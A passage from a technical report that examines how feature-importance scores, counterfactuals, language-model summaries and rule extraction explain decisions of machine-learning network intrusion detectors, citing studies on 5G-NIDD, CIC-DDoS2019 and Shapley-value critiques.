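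`Fwd IAT Mean` is the average gap between successive packets from the client (IAT stands for inter-arrival time). If n packets arrive at times t₁ to tₙ, the gaps add up to the time between the first and last packets, so

Fwd IAT Mean = (tₙ − t₁) / (n − 1).

The average gap between packets depends only on the number of packets and the times of the first and last. Eleven packets over five seconds always have an average gap of 0.5 seconds, whether a program sends one every half second, a person types unevenly, congestion delays some packets, or ten packets arrive at once and the last follows five seconds later. The standard deviation of the gaps would separate some of these cases, but it does not record the order of the gaps.

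`Total Length of Fwd Packets` counts the bytes the client sent. An SSH login produces a modest total from the encryption set-up and a password attempt. An attacker guessing a wrong password, an employee mistyping one and a monitoring script that logs in and leaves immediately can all produce similar totals. The feature also overlaps with another in the list, bytes per subflow, because the two are equal when a flow has only one subflow. Two of the four ranked features may therefore reflect much the same fact.

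### Why scores do not state a condition

An analyst who reads a signature knows exactly what the detector required, because Suricata counts a match if and only if all the signature's conditions are met. Those conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack, since an attacker can use other software and a harmless script can use libssh.

An importance score does not show that a feature was necessary for the alert. Suppose a detector raises an alert if a source has opened many connections or if its packets are unusually uniform. The two conditions are independent, and each holds for 10% of flows, so the average output is 0.19. For a flow that meets both conditions, the output is 1, and each feature gets a SHAP value of 0.405. If the analyst then finds that the connection count was a recording error, the output is still 1, because uniform packets are enough to raise the alert. An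 analyst who saw only the two equal scores might wrongly dismiss half the evidence for the alert.

A high score does not show that a feature was sufficient either. In the two-condition example from the previous section, the number of recent connections got most of the credit for the alert but could not have triggered it alone. Because half of all flows were short, that detector would have exactly the same global scores if it flagged long connections instead of short ones. Two detectors that never flag the same connection can therefore have identical importance lists. The trees contain exact cut-offs, which some methods write out as rules, but importance scores do not include them.

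An analyst can also rerun a signature on stored traffic, because Suricata can read packet captures. The analyst can check whether the signature fires on a known attack, count its false alarms on a month of harmless traffic, or raise the limit from five connections to twenty and compare the results. The results depend on which addresses are configured as inside and outside the network, and a capture that begins after the handshake may not trigger a signature that requires an established connection.

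An importance list can't be tested this way, because it contains nothing to run. The analyst needs the model, the tool that produced the flow records, and any processing steps in between. Keeping these together takes some effort. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that ties each formal result to a specific certified model and verifies the model's file by its hash, a digital fingerprint. The model expected 78 features, but the real evidence, such as firewall logs and Suricata alerts, could reliably supply only a handful, so the model classified a real attack as benign.

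### The case for statistics

The libssh signature works only because SSH sends its first line unencrypted, and the client sets what that line contains. Patator connects through a different library, Paramiko, which sends its own name, so the signature would have missed the attack behind the importance list. Sizes, times and packet counts remain visible after encryption begins and are harder to change than a name.

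Flow statistics can also describe behaviour that nobody has turned into a signature. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that automated tools tend to send packets of nearly fixed size, at regular intervals and mostly in one direction, while people produce more varied traffic. Even when no single value is suspicious, a tree ensemble can combine several weak signs, using cut-offs that a person would be unlikely to choose, without knowing which tool sent the traffic.

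A trained model can contain a pattern that no analyst has written as a rule, but only if something in its training data resembled that pattern, so it may still miss new attacks. When Bouke and colleagues tested detectors on families of attacks missing from the training data, the detection rate fell to zero. The weighted F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's performance, was still above 0.998 because benign flows were far more numerous and dominated the score.

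The two approaches can also be combined, for example by giving a learned detector the name of the client's software as an input. Importance scores mainly lack the explicit condition that a written rule gives the analyst. Most attempts to improve explanations try to restore either that condition or the link to the packets.

### From feature names to terms that analysts use

One approach is to give the model inputs with a clearer meaning. Bouke and colleagues calculate measures of entropy, or unpredictability, from the statistics already in a flow record. For packet sizes with standard deviation σ, their formula is

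h = ½ ln(2πeσ²),

which assumes a bell-shaped distribution. A low value suggests machine-like regularity, so "low packet-size entropy" is easier to connect with a hypothesis about the traffic than a bare standard deviation. Models with the entropy features came within 0.1 percentage points of the F1 score of models with conventional ones. This is unsurprising for the formula above. It rises whenever σ rises, and a tree uses only the order of values, so to a tree the two are interchangeable. Regular traffic can also be innocent, as with backups and monitoring.

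*xNIDS*, by Wei, Li and colleagues, describes a "semantic gap" between a detector's results and interpretations that people can act on. Their system finds the features that most influenced a deep learning detector's results and generates defence rules from them. In July 2026, Kumar and Thing's *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* introduced EXP-SEC, which has the same goal but uses a different method. EXP-SEC has three parts and was designed for neural networks rather than tree ensembles.

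The forensic module goes back to the traffic and isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alert. This gives the analyst something to inspect, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of an importance list. The cause is only probable because a detector may respond to a longer stretch of traffic without marking any packet as the cause.

The explanation module then scores features in groups, which can overlap and can differ in importance. Overlap suits network data, where the number of acknowledgements, for example, belongs with both the other TCP flags and the packet counts. If a method can put it in only one group, the other group's score will miss part of its effect. Scoring whole groups also helps with near-duplicates, such as the two byte counts above, which would otherwise split their importance between them.

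The mapping module translates the scores, in several stages, into explanations in terms that security analysts use. This adds information that was not in the detector. A low byte count and a short duration might mean "failed login" on port 22 but something quite different on port 80, so the translation can be wrong even when the scores are right.

Kumar and Thing compared EXP-SEC with xNIDS, which they call the best existing framework. EXP-SEC did better on measures that account for groups and overlaps, the kind of structure it was built to handle. The two performed similarly on the conventional measures of descriptive accuracy (how far the detector's output changes when the top features are removed), sparsity (how few features carry most of the weight) and stability. EXP-SEC therefore showed no clear gain in identifying individual features.

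xNIDS may also be a weaker baseline than that description suggests. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that xNIDS explanations were generally less faithful than its own and varied between runs. xNIDS was also the slowest method on the intrusion detection task, at about two hours.

Kumar and Thing's summary of their results includes a demonstration of the output format on one detector but no test with analysts, so the claim that the format is analyst-friendly rests on its design. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) did involve analysts. It used alerts from the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology, and analysts helped identify the features that matter when classifying an alert. Those features can be used to judge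 whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is useful.

### The smallest change that would cancel an alert

A counterfactual explanation restores a condition for a single alert. It describes a similar flow that the detector would have classified as benign, ideally the most similar one. In symbols, for a flow x, the method looks for a flow x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to p(x′) < c,

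where d measures the distance between two flows, p is the detector's score and c is the score at which it raises an alert.

The learned rule from the first section raises an alert when a flow uses port 22 and the server sends fewer than 3,000 bytes. For a flow with 2,600 bytes, the counterfactual could be "no alert if the server had sent 400 more bytes", from which the analyst learns the cut-off and how close the flow was to it. In the "or" example above, the counterfactual would have to change both the connection count and the packet sizes, so the analyst would learn that neither condition was necessary for the alert.

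The choice of distance can make the answer useless, though. In raw numbers, the nearest benign flow in the port 22 example is one to port 23, because that changes a single value by 1. The analyst learns only that the detector would not have flagged the same flow to a different service. A practical method needs a sensible scale for each feature and a list of the features it may change.

A counterfactual method also needs to produce flows that could exist. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, set out rules for valid records, for example that an average must lie between the minimum and maximum, and that non-TCP traffic cannot have TCP flags. They apply these rules to importance methods, which also run the model on invented flows, but counterfactuals need the same checks. Adding 400 bytes without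 adjusting the average packet size or the packet count would produce an impossible flow.

*Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) generates counterfactuals with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records. It then uses decision trees to summarise the counterfactuals as rules that defenders could apply. Such rules are closer to signatures than importance rankings are. But they describe how the detector separates attacks from normal traffic, which may be wrong, and an attacker who obtained them would learn what to change to avoid detection.

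### Putting scores into prose

Language models can also make scores readable. *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) points out that nearly all earlier work gave practitioners more metrics, and that few researchers had tried explanations for readers with no knowledge of machine learning or supplied the background needed to understand why a feature might matter. "Init Win F.Bytes: 0.0079" means little to someone who has never heard of a TCP window, but a language model can explain the term in a sentence.

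Later systems add outside information. *eX-NIDS* (2025) puts context about a flagged flow and relevant threat intelligence into the language model's prompt. Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, focus on what the analyst should do next. Their neural networks classify each flow as benign or as one of two kinds of denial-of-service attack, which overloads a machine with traffic. A language model then writes a report using retrieved reference material. These reports scored higher than those from a language model without retrieval on every automated measure in the study.

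The extra information also makes it harder to tell where a reason came from. *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as an advantage that a language model is not limited to the features that looked anomalous to the detector. This may well help an analyst investigate an alert, but any reason based on other features may be an invented explanation of why the detector raised it.

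Suppose the detector flags a single SSH flow, mainly because of its window size and how few bytes the server sent. A language model might write that "the source made repeated failed login attempts, consistent with an automated guessing tool". An expert would find this plausible, and it could be correct. But if the flow record doesn't include the number of attempts or whether a login succeeded, neither can have affected the detector's score. People make the same leap, as Vela and Pellicer did when they inferred data theft from a long, high-volume transfer.

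An analyst can easily find some of these additions by comparing the prose with the detector's inputs, because anything it cites that is not an input, such as a failed login, must have come from elsewhere. It is harder to check a sentence that names a real input but gives the wrong reason for its effect. *HiFi-XAI* tries to produce prose that is both faithful and readable. It attributes part of the problem to the scores themselves, arguing that SHAP and LIME wrongly treat related network features as independent. If so, a language model could report the scores accurately and still mislead the analyst.

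A signature also contains both conditions and interpretation. "Likely BruteForce Attack" is a person's opinion, but it is in the `msg` option, separate from the text match and the threshold, so an analyst can disagree with it and still know what triggered the alert. A prose explanation could separate them too, by listing the detector's inputs and scores first and marking everything else as background.

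## Do the scores describe the model faithfully?

TreeSHAP calculates SHAP values exactly, without sampling, so the value beside an alert is normally correct by SHAP's own definition. An analyst may take it to mean something else, such as which facts about the flow the alert depended on. Checking whether that reading is safe requires comparing the scores with the model's behaviour, and the result depends a good deal on the method of comparison.

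### Removing features and watching the output

The usual test is to remove an explanation's highest-ranked features from a flow and run the model again. If the output falls much further than it does after removing random features, the ranking has identified features the model uses. A trained model can't run with a feature missing, so "removing" one means replacing its value with a neutral one, called a baseline.

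*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* uses a version called faithfulness correlation. The tester picks many random groups of features, and for each group B calculates two numbers for a record x:

- the sum of the explanation's scores for the features in B
- M(x) − M(x with the features in B set to the baseline), where M is the model's output.

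The result is the correlation between the two numbers across all groups. A value of 1 means higher scores always go with proportionally larger drops in the output, and 0 means the scores don't predict the drops.

Correct scores can still get a low result. The two-condition detector from earlier raises an alert if the source has opened many connections (A) and the connection is short (B). For an alert, the SHAP values of A and B are 0.675 and 0.275. Suppose the baseline is a flow with neither condition. Replacing A, B or both cancels the alert, so the drop is 1 every time, while the sums of the scores are 0.675, 0.275 and 0.95. The correlation is undefined because the drops never vary. SHAP averages over all the background traffic, while the test compares the alert with a single flow, so the two need not agree.

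A feature's score also depends on the baseline, which is the value a tester substitutes for the real one. The learned rule in the first section required fewer than 3,000 bytes from the server. If a tester replaces 2,600 bytes with a typical value of 2,900, the output stays the same because both values are under the limit. The feature then appears to have no effect, even though the alert depended on it.

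Altering a flow can also produce a record that no real connection could. The web request in the first section lasted 0.254 seconds and carried 372 bytes, or about 1,460 bytes per second. If a tester changes the duration to 60 seconds and leaves the other columns alone, the record shows 372 bytes sent over a minute at 1,460 bytes per second. The trees still return an output, because every record ends up at some leaf, but the training data contained no such record. A large drop in the output may then come from the contradiction rather than from the loss of the original duration. Permutation importance and the interventional version of SHAP have the same problem. Retraining the model without the feature avoids it, but then the test measures a new model instead of the one that was explained.

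A dishonest developer can also manipulate explanations so that a detector appears to rely on respectable features.

### What a duplicated feature does to the scores

Flow records contain many nearly duplicate features. In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) found that 15 of the 91 features in one dataset and 30 of the 77 in another had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some other feature.

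Suppose the flow record in the two-condition detector has a second column identical to A. Both columns offer the same splits, so a tree needs only one of them, and the choice is arbitrary and can change with the random seed. One training run may produce a tree that uses A, and another may produce a tree that uses the copy. The two trees give the same output for every real flow, but their importance lists have different features at the top.

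An ensemble can use several copies at once. The next table gives the scores for a single tree, for two trees that use one copy each, and for three trees that use one copy each and decide by majority vote. The SHAP values explain the average of the trees' outputs for an alert.

| Model | SHAP value of each copy of A | SHAP value of B | Permutation importance of each copy of A | Permutation importance of B |
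|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0.675 for the copy it uses, 0 for others | 0.275 | 0.09 for the copy it uses, 0 for others | 0.05 |
| Two trees | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Three trees | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.05 |

With three copies of A, B has the highest SHAP value, although the detector uses A exactly as before. Permutation importance gives each copy of A a score of zero, because shuffling one copy causes errors in only one tree, and the other two outvote it, so accuracy stays at 100%. Each number in the table is correct for its column, but it would be wrong to conclude that the number of recent connections hardly matters.

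This case is easy to fix. Adding up the SHAP values of the copies gives 0.675 again, and shuffling all the copies together gives 0.09. Both methods require knowing which features belong together, which is harder when they overlap only partly. EXP-SEC, the system described in the previous section, scores overlapping groups for this reason.

Another option is to remove near-duplicate features before training. In *5G-NIDD*, which describes a dataset from a 5G test network, Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2022) looked for pairs of features with a correlation above 0.90 and dropped whichever feature had the weaker link to the label. Subasi and colleagues dropped every feature that had a strongly correlated partner. By their description, this step removes both members of a pair, along with any information that only the pair carried. The top features then changed, which they count as a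 further source of inconsistency, but some change was inevitable because the removed features could no longer be ranked.

LEMNA, an explanation method designed for security models, approximates the model near one record with a mixture of linear formulas and handles correlated features with a penalty called the fused lasso (described in Kumar and Thing, 2024). The penalty pushes neighbouring features towards similar weights. This makes sense for a sequence, such as the bytes of a program, but the order of the columns in a flow record is mostly a matter of convention.

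### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Subasi and colleagues made the broadest case against importance scores in intrusion detection. They used two public datasets. The first, 5G-NIDD, has 1,215,890 flows, 39% of them benign. The second, part of the CIC-DDoS2019 dataset of denial-of-service attacks, has 674,463 flows, only 4,016 (0.6%) of them benign. On each, they trained decision trees, ridge classifiers (linear formulas with a penalty on large weights), and a neural network with two hidden layers of ten nodes. They ran each test ten times and averaged the performance scores.

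With so few benign flows in the second dataset, a detector that flagged everything would be 99.4% accurate. They therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP is the number of attacks flagged, TN the number of benign flows passed, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed attacks. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. One neural network, trained on only three features, had an accuracy of 99.8% but an MCC of 0.87. It had flagged 131 of the 635 benign flows in the test data, about one in five.

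With all the features, the decision trees had an MCC above 0.99 on both datasets. The neural network did as well on 5G-NIDD and reached 0.985 on the denial-of-service data. The ridge classifiers reached 0.98 and 0.94, respectively. All these models performed well enough for their explanations to be worth comparing.

On 5G-NIDD, the explanations largely agreed. Seq and sTtl ranked first and second for the decision trees by impurity importance, permutation importance and SHAP. They were also the top two for the ridge classifiers, and changing the random seed made no difference. For the neural network, Seq always ranked first, followed by two other features. On the denial-of-service data, the top features changed with the seed, the model and the method. Subasi's group show six rankings for decision trees, from three methods with two seeds each, and report that the top feature differed among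 them.

They then tested whether one model's top features were useful to another. They trained a new decision tree on only the top three features from one model and method, and counted the set as transferable if the tree reached an MCC of 0.95. Only one of five sets passed on 5G-NIDD, and four of eleven on the denial-of-service data.

Finally, they changed the neural network's training settings on the denial-of-service data. They raised the number of flows the network processed at a time from 256 to 512, changed the split between training and test data from 85/15 to 75/25, and replaced the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. Standard measures such as accuracy moved by no more than 0.1%, and MCC by no more than 2%, but the top SHAP features changed. The list of top features after all three changes shared only `Init_Win_bytes_forward` with the list after changing the algorithm alone.

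### Do unstable rankings have any practical value?

Subasi and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations have "no tangible practical value for cybersecurity experts". Their reasons are that the explanations are inconsistent and that no one can tell from a list of features what to do next.

Most of this inconsistency is not evidence that the scores are unfaithful, because each new seed or setting produces a new model. Two equally accurate models can rely on different features, like the two trees that used different copies of A, and an explanation that stayed the same would then be wrong about at least one of them. A test of faithfulness has to hold the model fixed. The study does this when it applies several methods to one model, but those methods measure different things, so we should expect some disagreement.

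The models may also have differed more than the accuracy figures suggest. The denial-of-service data has only 4,016 benign flows, and 0.1% of all its flows is about 670. Two detectors whose accuracy differs by 0.1% could therefore classify a sixth of the benign flows differently. The 2% range in MCC limits how large this difference can be, but it also shows that the networks were not interchangeable.

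The transfer test measures whether three features are enough to train a new tree, not whether a feature list describes the old model. A detector that spreads its reliance over twenty features would fail the test even if its list were perfectly faithful. On 5G-NIDD, for example, four of the five feature sets came from models whose top two features were Seq and sTtl, the most stable pair in the study, and at least three of those four sets failed.

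Subasi's group recommend forests and boosted trees as starting points for intrusion detection, but they tested the explanations of single trees only. A single tree can change a lot when its training data change slightly, because a different first split alters everything below it. A forest averages hundreds of trees, so its rankings should vary less from seed to seed. The group also show just two example seeds for most rankings and give no measure of how much the rankings moved.

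The study's proposed alternatives are counterfactuals and prototypes (typical examples to which a model compares each new case), but these don't avoid the problem either. A counterfactual depends on the model's cut-offs, which can move with retraining. The study found that the decision trees changed with the seed, so the rules read from them would have changed too.

Their second reason is harder to dismiss. A list of top features, such as the minimum idle time, the spread of packet lengths and the client's first window size, doesn't tell an analyst what to check. This argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it on anyone. Instability makes the problem worse for an analyst whose detector is retrained every week, since similar alerts may come with different reasons each time. It also undermines papers that train one model and present its top ten features as facts about the attack.

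People who build detectors can still get something from the scores. The best example is the most stable result in the study.

### What Seq and sTtl measure

Samarakoon's group produced the flow records in 5G-NIDD with Argus, an open-source tool. Debian's *RA(1)*, the manual page for the program that prints Argus records, defines `seq` as the "argus sequence number" and lists it under transport information with the Argus sensor's identifier, separately from the traffic measurements. The field therefore appears to number the records as Argus writes them, so an attacker's traffic would not normally contain it.

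A record's place in the sequence could still separate attacks from benign flows in this dataset because of how the traffic was recorded. Samarakoon and colleagues captured each type of attack in its own session. Denial-of-service sessions lasted 30 minutes, and each attacker was active for only ten of those minutes, on a fixed schedule. They saved the traffic from the two base stations separately and converted it to flow records before combining the records. A record's position would then indicate roughly when it occurred, and therefore whether an attack was running. Floods also generate records much faster than people browsing the web, so they would fill long stretches of the sequence.

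This is an inference from the documentation, and retraining the models without Seq would test it. But it fits the dataset's feature ranking, which compares the variation between attack and benign flows with the variation inside each group. Seq came first with a score of about 330,000, followed by Offset with 224,000 and sTtl with 190,000. According to the Argus manual, `offset` is the record's byte position in the file. If that is what the column contains, the two highest-ranked features describe Argus's output rather than the network.

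The third, sTtl, is the time-to-live value in packets from the source. The sender's operating system sets a starting value, often 64 or 128, and each router lowers it by one. In this dataset, the attacks came from Raspberry Pi computers connected to the 5G network through a separate modem, while the benign traffic came from mobile phones. The modem may have lowered the attackers' values by one. If so, sTtl partly identifies the equipment, and an attacker using a phone would look benign.

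Samarakoon's group removed IP addresses and ports before ranking the features because they thought these would identify the attacks outright. The same reasoning seems to apply to Seq. A stable and faithful score can therefore reflect an artefact of the recording, and a developer who looked up the top feature in the manual would have good reason to distrust the detector.

### When methods disagree about the same model

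Explanations can disagree even without retraining. Kumar and Thing examined four deep learning detectors (Kitsune, HorusEye, ENIDrift and HELAD) on two attack datasets. They explained each detector with SHAP and with TRUSTEE, a tool that trains a small decision tree to imitate a model. The two explanations conflicted for most of the detectors.

We can't tell from this conflict alone which explanation is wrong. TRUSTEE describes how a model behaves across many records, while SHAP explains individual predictions. The tree that TRUSTEE extracts may also not match the model exactly. If two features carry similar information, the tree can use one where the model uses the other and still produce nearly the same outputs.

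Even with a fully known formula, the most important feature can depend on the definition of importance. Subasi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an attack from traffic density T, on a scale from 0 to 10, and recent attack history H, from 0 to 1:

score = 0.9 × (1 if T is above 7, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × H.

T matters nine times as much as H if importance is measured by the weights. H matters more if importance is measured by how the score responds to a tiny change in each input, because the score steps at T = 7 and a tiny change in T has no effect anywhere else. Trees are made of such steps, so methods that rely on tiny changes are a poor fit for them.

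The study at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) compared four methods on one model, using real alerts that Suricata raised over 60 days in early 2022. Analysts had labelled groups of these alerts as important or irrelevant, and the researchers trained a neural network on 20,000 of the groups to tell the two apart. The network therefore ranks alerts that signatures have already raised and does not detect attacks itself. It was right in more than 99% of test cases.

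Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, appeared earlier in this report. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for a record with its activity for a reference input, and Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the actual record. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* reports these averages over 2,000 test records.

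| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Overlap with analysts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.34 |

Monotonicity, another test of faithfulness, adds features in order of importance and checks whether their effect on the model's output follows that order. DeepLIFT did best on both this test and the correlation test, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the test. Integrated Gradients rose from last by correlation to second by monotonicity, while LIME fell from second to last.

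The last column compares each explanation with five features that TalTech's analysts consider useful for judging an alert, including the signature's number, how often the signature fires per day, and whether a clustering algorithm had marked the alert group as unusual. It shows the share of these five features that also appear in the method's top five. On average, DeepLIFT's top five included 3.4 of them and Integrated Gradients' included 1.7.

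The study calls this measure reliability and concludes that the overlap validates the explanations, but the overlap shows only that they are plausible. A method that always listed the analysts' preferred features would have scored perfectly, whatever the network relied on. The methods do rank in the same order on overlap as on faithfulness correlation. This is modest evidence that the network used those features, but it depends on the faithfulness test and not on the overlap alone.

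These results also don't carry over directly to tree ensembles. DeepLIFT works only on neural networks, and the SHAP scores came from an approximation designed for neural networks rather than from TreeSHAP.

### The formal case against Shapley values

A separate line of criticism concerns Shapley values computed exactly and without retraining. It starts from a logical definition of what a prediction depended on. A set of feature values is sufficient if it guarantees the model's output whatever values the other features take, and minimal if dropping any member breaks that guarantee. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They prove that Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one the highest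 score.

One of their small examples translates into a detector. It raises an alert for an SSH connection if the source has recently opened many connections, and for any other traffic if the upload is large. Suppose every combination of the three yes-or-no features is equally common. An SSH connection with a large upload, from a source with many recent connections, raises an alert. Its Shapley values are 0.375 for the connection count, 0.125 for the upload and 0 for being SSH.

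An analyst would find these scores misleading. The upload gets some of the credit even though the detector never checks uploads for SSH traffic, and the service gets none even though it determined which test applied. The service scores zero because the formula averages two effects that cancel. If only the connection count is known, learning that the traffic is SSH raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If only the upload is known, the same fact lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5.

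In another example, a detector raises an alert if the traffic is SSH and exactly one of three checks fails. When an SSH flow passes all three checks, the detector raises no alert. It would raise none for any other service either, so the service is irrelevant to this prediction. Yet the service gets a Shapley value of 0.17, while each check gets −0.12. The service's value is positive because the formula includes how much learning that the traffic is SSH raises the chance of an alert before the check results are known.

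Huang and Marques-Silva show how to build such cases with any number of features above a small minimum, for instance by adding a switch that chooses between two copies of a rule. Their proofs don't establish how often these cases arise in practice. With five yes-or-no features there are about 4.3 billion possible detectors, and the proofs guarantee that at least 14 of them have a relevant feature with a score of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds loose and leave the true frequency open. The proofs also assume that all inputs are equally likely, which is never true of network traffic. In the SSH example, the score becomes slightly negative instead of zero if large uploads are more common than high connection counts, but it is no easier to interpret.

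*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance answer different questions, so neither can be used to refute the other. It argues that a measure of importance has failed if it gives zero to a feature that is crucial to a prediction and the top score to one that plays no part in explaining or changing it. It also cites earlier descriptions of Shapley values as a measure of a feature's influence on the prediction.

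The reply seems right about the mathematics. A feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if it never changes the output for any flow, and in both examples the service does change it for some flows. But the critics are right about how people use the scores. An analyst reads a waterfall plot to learn what a particular alert depended on, and nothing in the plot indicates that the scores may reflect averages instead. Later work has extended the criticism beyond yes-or-no detectors. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples with numerical inputs and outputs, including whole families of continuous models.

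*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes fixing the scores by changing v(S), the value assigned to each set of known features, while keeping Shapley's way of dividing credit. One option is to set v(S) to 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the first SSH example, the connection count then gets 0.67 and the other two features get 0.17 each, so the service now gets some credit. In the second example, the service gets zero.

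Logical explanations are also practical for tree ensembles. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compares TreeSHAP with VoTE-XAI, a program that finds minimal sufficient sets. VoTE-XAI starts with all the values in a flow and removes them one at a time, restoring a value only if the remaining ones no longer guarantee the prediction. The paper applies both methods to 268 attacks that gradient-boosted trees from XGBoost detected correctly, drawn from three datasets including 5G-NIDD.

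On 5G-NIDD, VoTE-XAI's sets contained 6 to 15 features, while 20 to 25 features had positive SHAP values. The gap is partly due to counting every positive SHAP value, however small. Finding one set took about 0.002 seconds, compared with 0.032 for SHAP. But an alert can have hundreds of minimal sets, and finding them all took up to nine seconds on 5G-NIDD. On a dataset with 478 features, it took about 17 hours for a single type of attack.

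The features with the highest SHAP values all appeared in VoTE-XAI's sets, but some features in those sets had low SHAP values. For example, dTtl, the time-to-live value in packets from the destination, appeared in at least 83% of the minimal sets for several attacks, but its average SHAP value was zero for most attacks. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani take such cases as a sign that SHAP misses important indicators, in part because the features in VoTE-XAI's sets match known characteristics of the attacks. That match again concerns how plausible the explanations are rather than how faithfully they describe the model.

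The gap may also arise because a logical guarantee has to hold for every combination of the remaining features' values, including impossible ones. The study defines another feature, dHops, as 255 minus dTtl, but VoTE-XAI, as described, lets the two vary independently. It may therefore keep dTtl in a set only to rule out records in which the two contradict each other. In that case, dTtl could have little effect on the model's predictions for real traffic, as SHAP indicates, even though the guarantee fails without it.

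The two methods did agree about Seq. It had the highest average SHAP value for the attacks in 5G-NIDD, and it appeared in every minimal set for all but one type of attack. But if Seq is only a record number, VoTE-XAI's proof that the detector's verdicts depend on it gives the analyst no evidence of an attack to look for in the packets.

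## Can what a model has learned be written out as readable rules?

Some algorithms learn rules directly, so there is nothing to extract afterwards. Wenke Lee and Salvatore Stolfo, computer scientists at Columbia University, were building intrusion detectors this way in the late 1990s. In *Data Mining Approaches for Intrusion Detection* (1998), they looked for consistent patterns in the behaviour of programs and users, then trained classifiers on the features in those patterns. They wanted to save labour, since experts had coded many detectors of the time by hand. Lee, Park and Stolfo complained in *Automated Intrusion Detection Using NFR* that every change took a lot of programming and debugging. Their framework generated models for Network Flight Recorder, an existing detection product.

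Lee, Stolfo and Mok's *Mining Audit Data to Build Intrusion Detection Models* used RIPPER, a rule learner that William Cohen published in 1995. RIPPER builds one rule at a time, starting with an empty rule for the rarer class, say attacks. It keeps adding the condition that best separates attacks from the rest until the rule covers no benign training records. It then tests the rule on records it had set aside and deletes any final conditions that don't help there. After removing the records that the rule covers, it starts on the next rule. Records that no rule covers get the default label, benign. For the password guessing in the first section, the result might be "if the service is SSH and the source has opened at least 10 connections in the past minute, attack; otherwise benign", which is very close to the hand-written signature.

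Like a tree, RIPPER can use such a count only if the records include it. Lee, Stolfo and Mok, in *Mining in a Data-flow Environment*, therefore worked out how to build such features from frequent patterns in lower-level data. The feature `same_srv_rate`, from the first section, comes from this line of work. Some features take much longer than others to calculate on live traffic, and *Learning Cost-Sensitive Classification Rules for Network Intrusion Detection using RIPPER* (1999) is about making the learner take that time into account.

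Most researchers have since moved to tree ensembles and neural networks, usually for better accuracy, and these models don't produce a list of rules.

### From one path to a whole forest

A single tree is easy to convert. The algorithm joins the tests along each path with "and", and merges repeated tests on the same feature, so that "under 10 seconds" followed by "under 4 seconds" becomes "under 4 seconds". The small tree in the first section has three leaves and gives three rules:

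- If the port is not 22, the probability of attack is 5%.
- If the port is 22 and the server sent at least 3,000 bytes, it is 0%.
- If the port is 22 and the server sent fewer than 3,000 bytes, it is 96%.

Every flow matches exactly one of these rules, and together they are the tree. Nothing gets lost in the conversion.

A rule for a forest has to guarantee the outcome of the vote, so a path through one tree is not enough, because the other trees can outvote it. Suppose each tree makes a single yes-or-no test, no two trees share a test, and the majority decides. With three trees, three rules describe the forest completely: alert if the first and second tests pass, or the first and third, or the second and third. With 11 trees the shortest complete list has 462 rules, and with 21 trees it has 352,716. Real trees contain dozens of tests each. They also overlap, which removes some combinations,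 but far too few to leave a list a person could read.

Analysts can still get exact rules for a single alert, such as VoTE-XAI's minimal sufficient sets from the previous section, but each of these rules describes only one flow.

The alternative is to ignore the model's internals and look for rules that reproduce its outputs. *Anomaly Detection Framework Using Rule Extraction for Efficient Intrusion Detection* (2014) describes an algorithm that keeps creating rules until they cover the whole dataset without a mistake, leaving out conditions that don't affect the result. Allowing no mistakes can make the list long, because a single unusual record may need its own rule. Later methods accept some mistakes to get a shorter list.

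### Training a small tree to imitate the detector

Trustee, which Kumar and Thing compared with SHAP in the previous section, is the best-known method of this kind for network security. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, designed it to work on any model that can return a prediction. It builds the imitation, called a surrogate tree, in these steps:

1. Run every training record through the model and replace the record's true label with the model's answer.
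2. Draw a random sample, typically 30% of the records, and divide it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a decision tree on the training part.
4. Find the test records on which the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the pool again with the model's answers, so that later samples contain more of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
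6. Prune this tree to the *k* branches that cover the most records.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6, typically ten times, and return the pruned tree that agrees most with the others on average.

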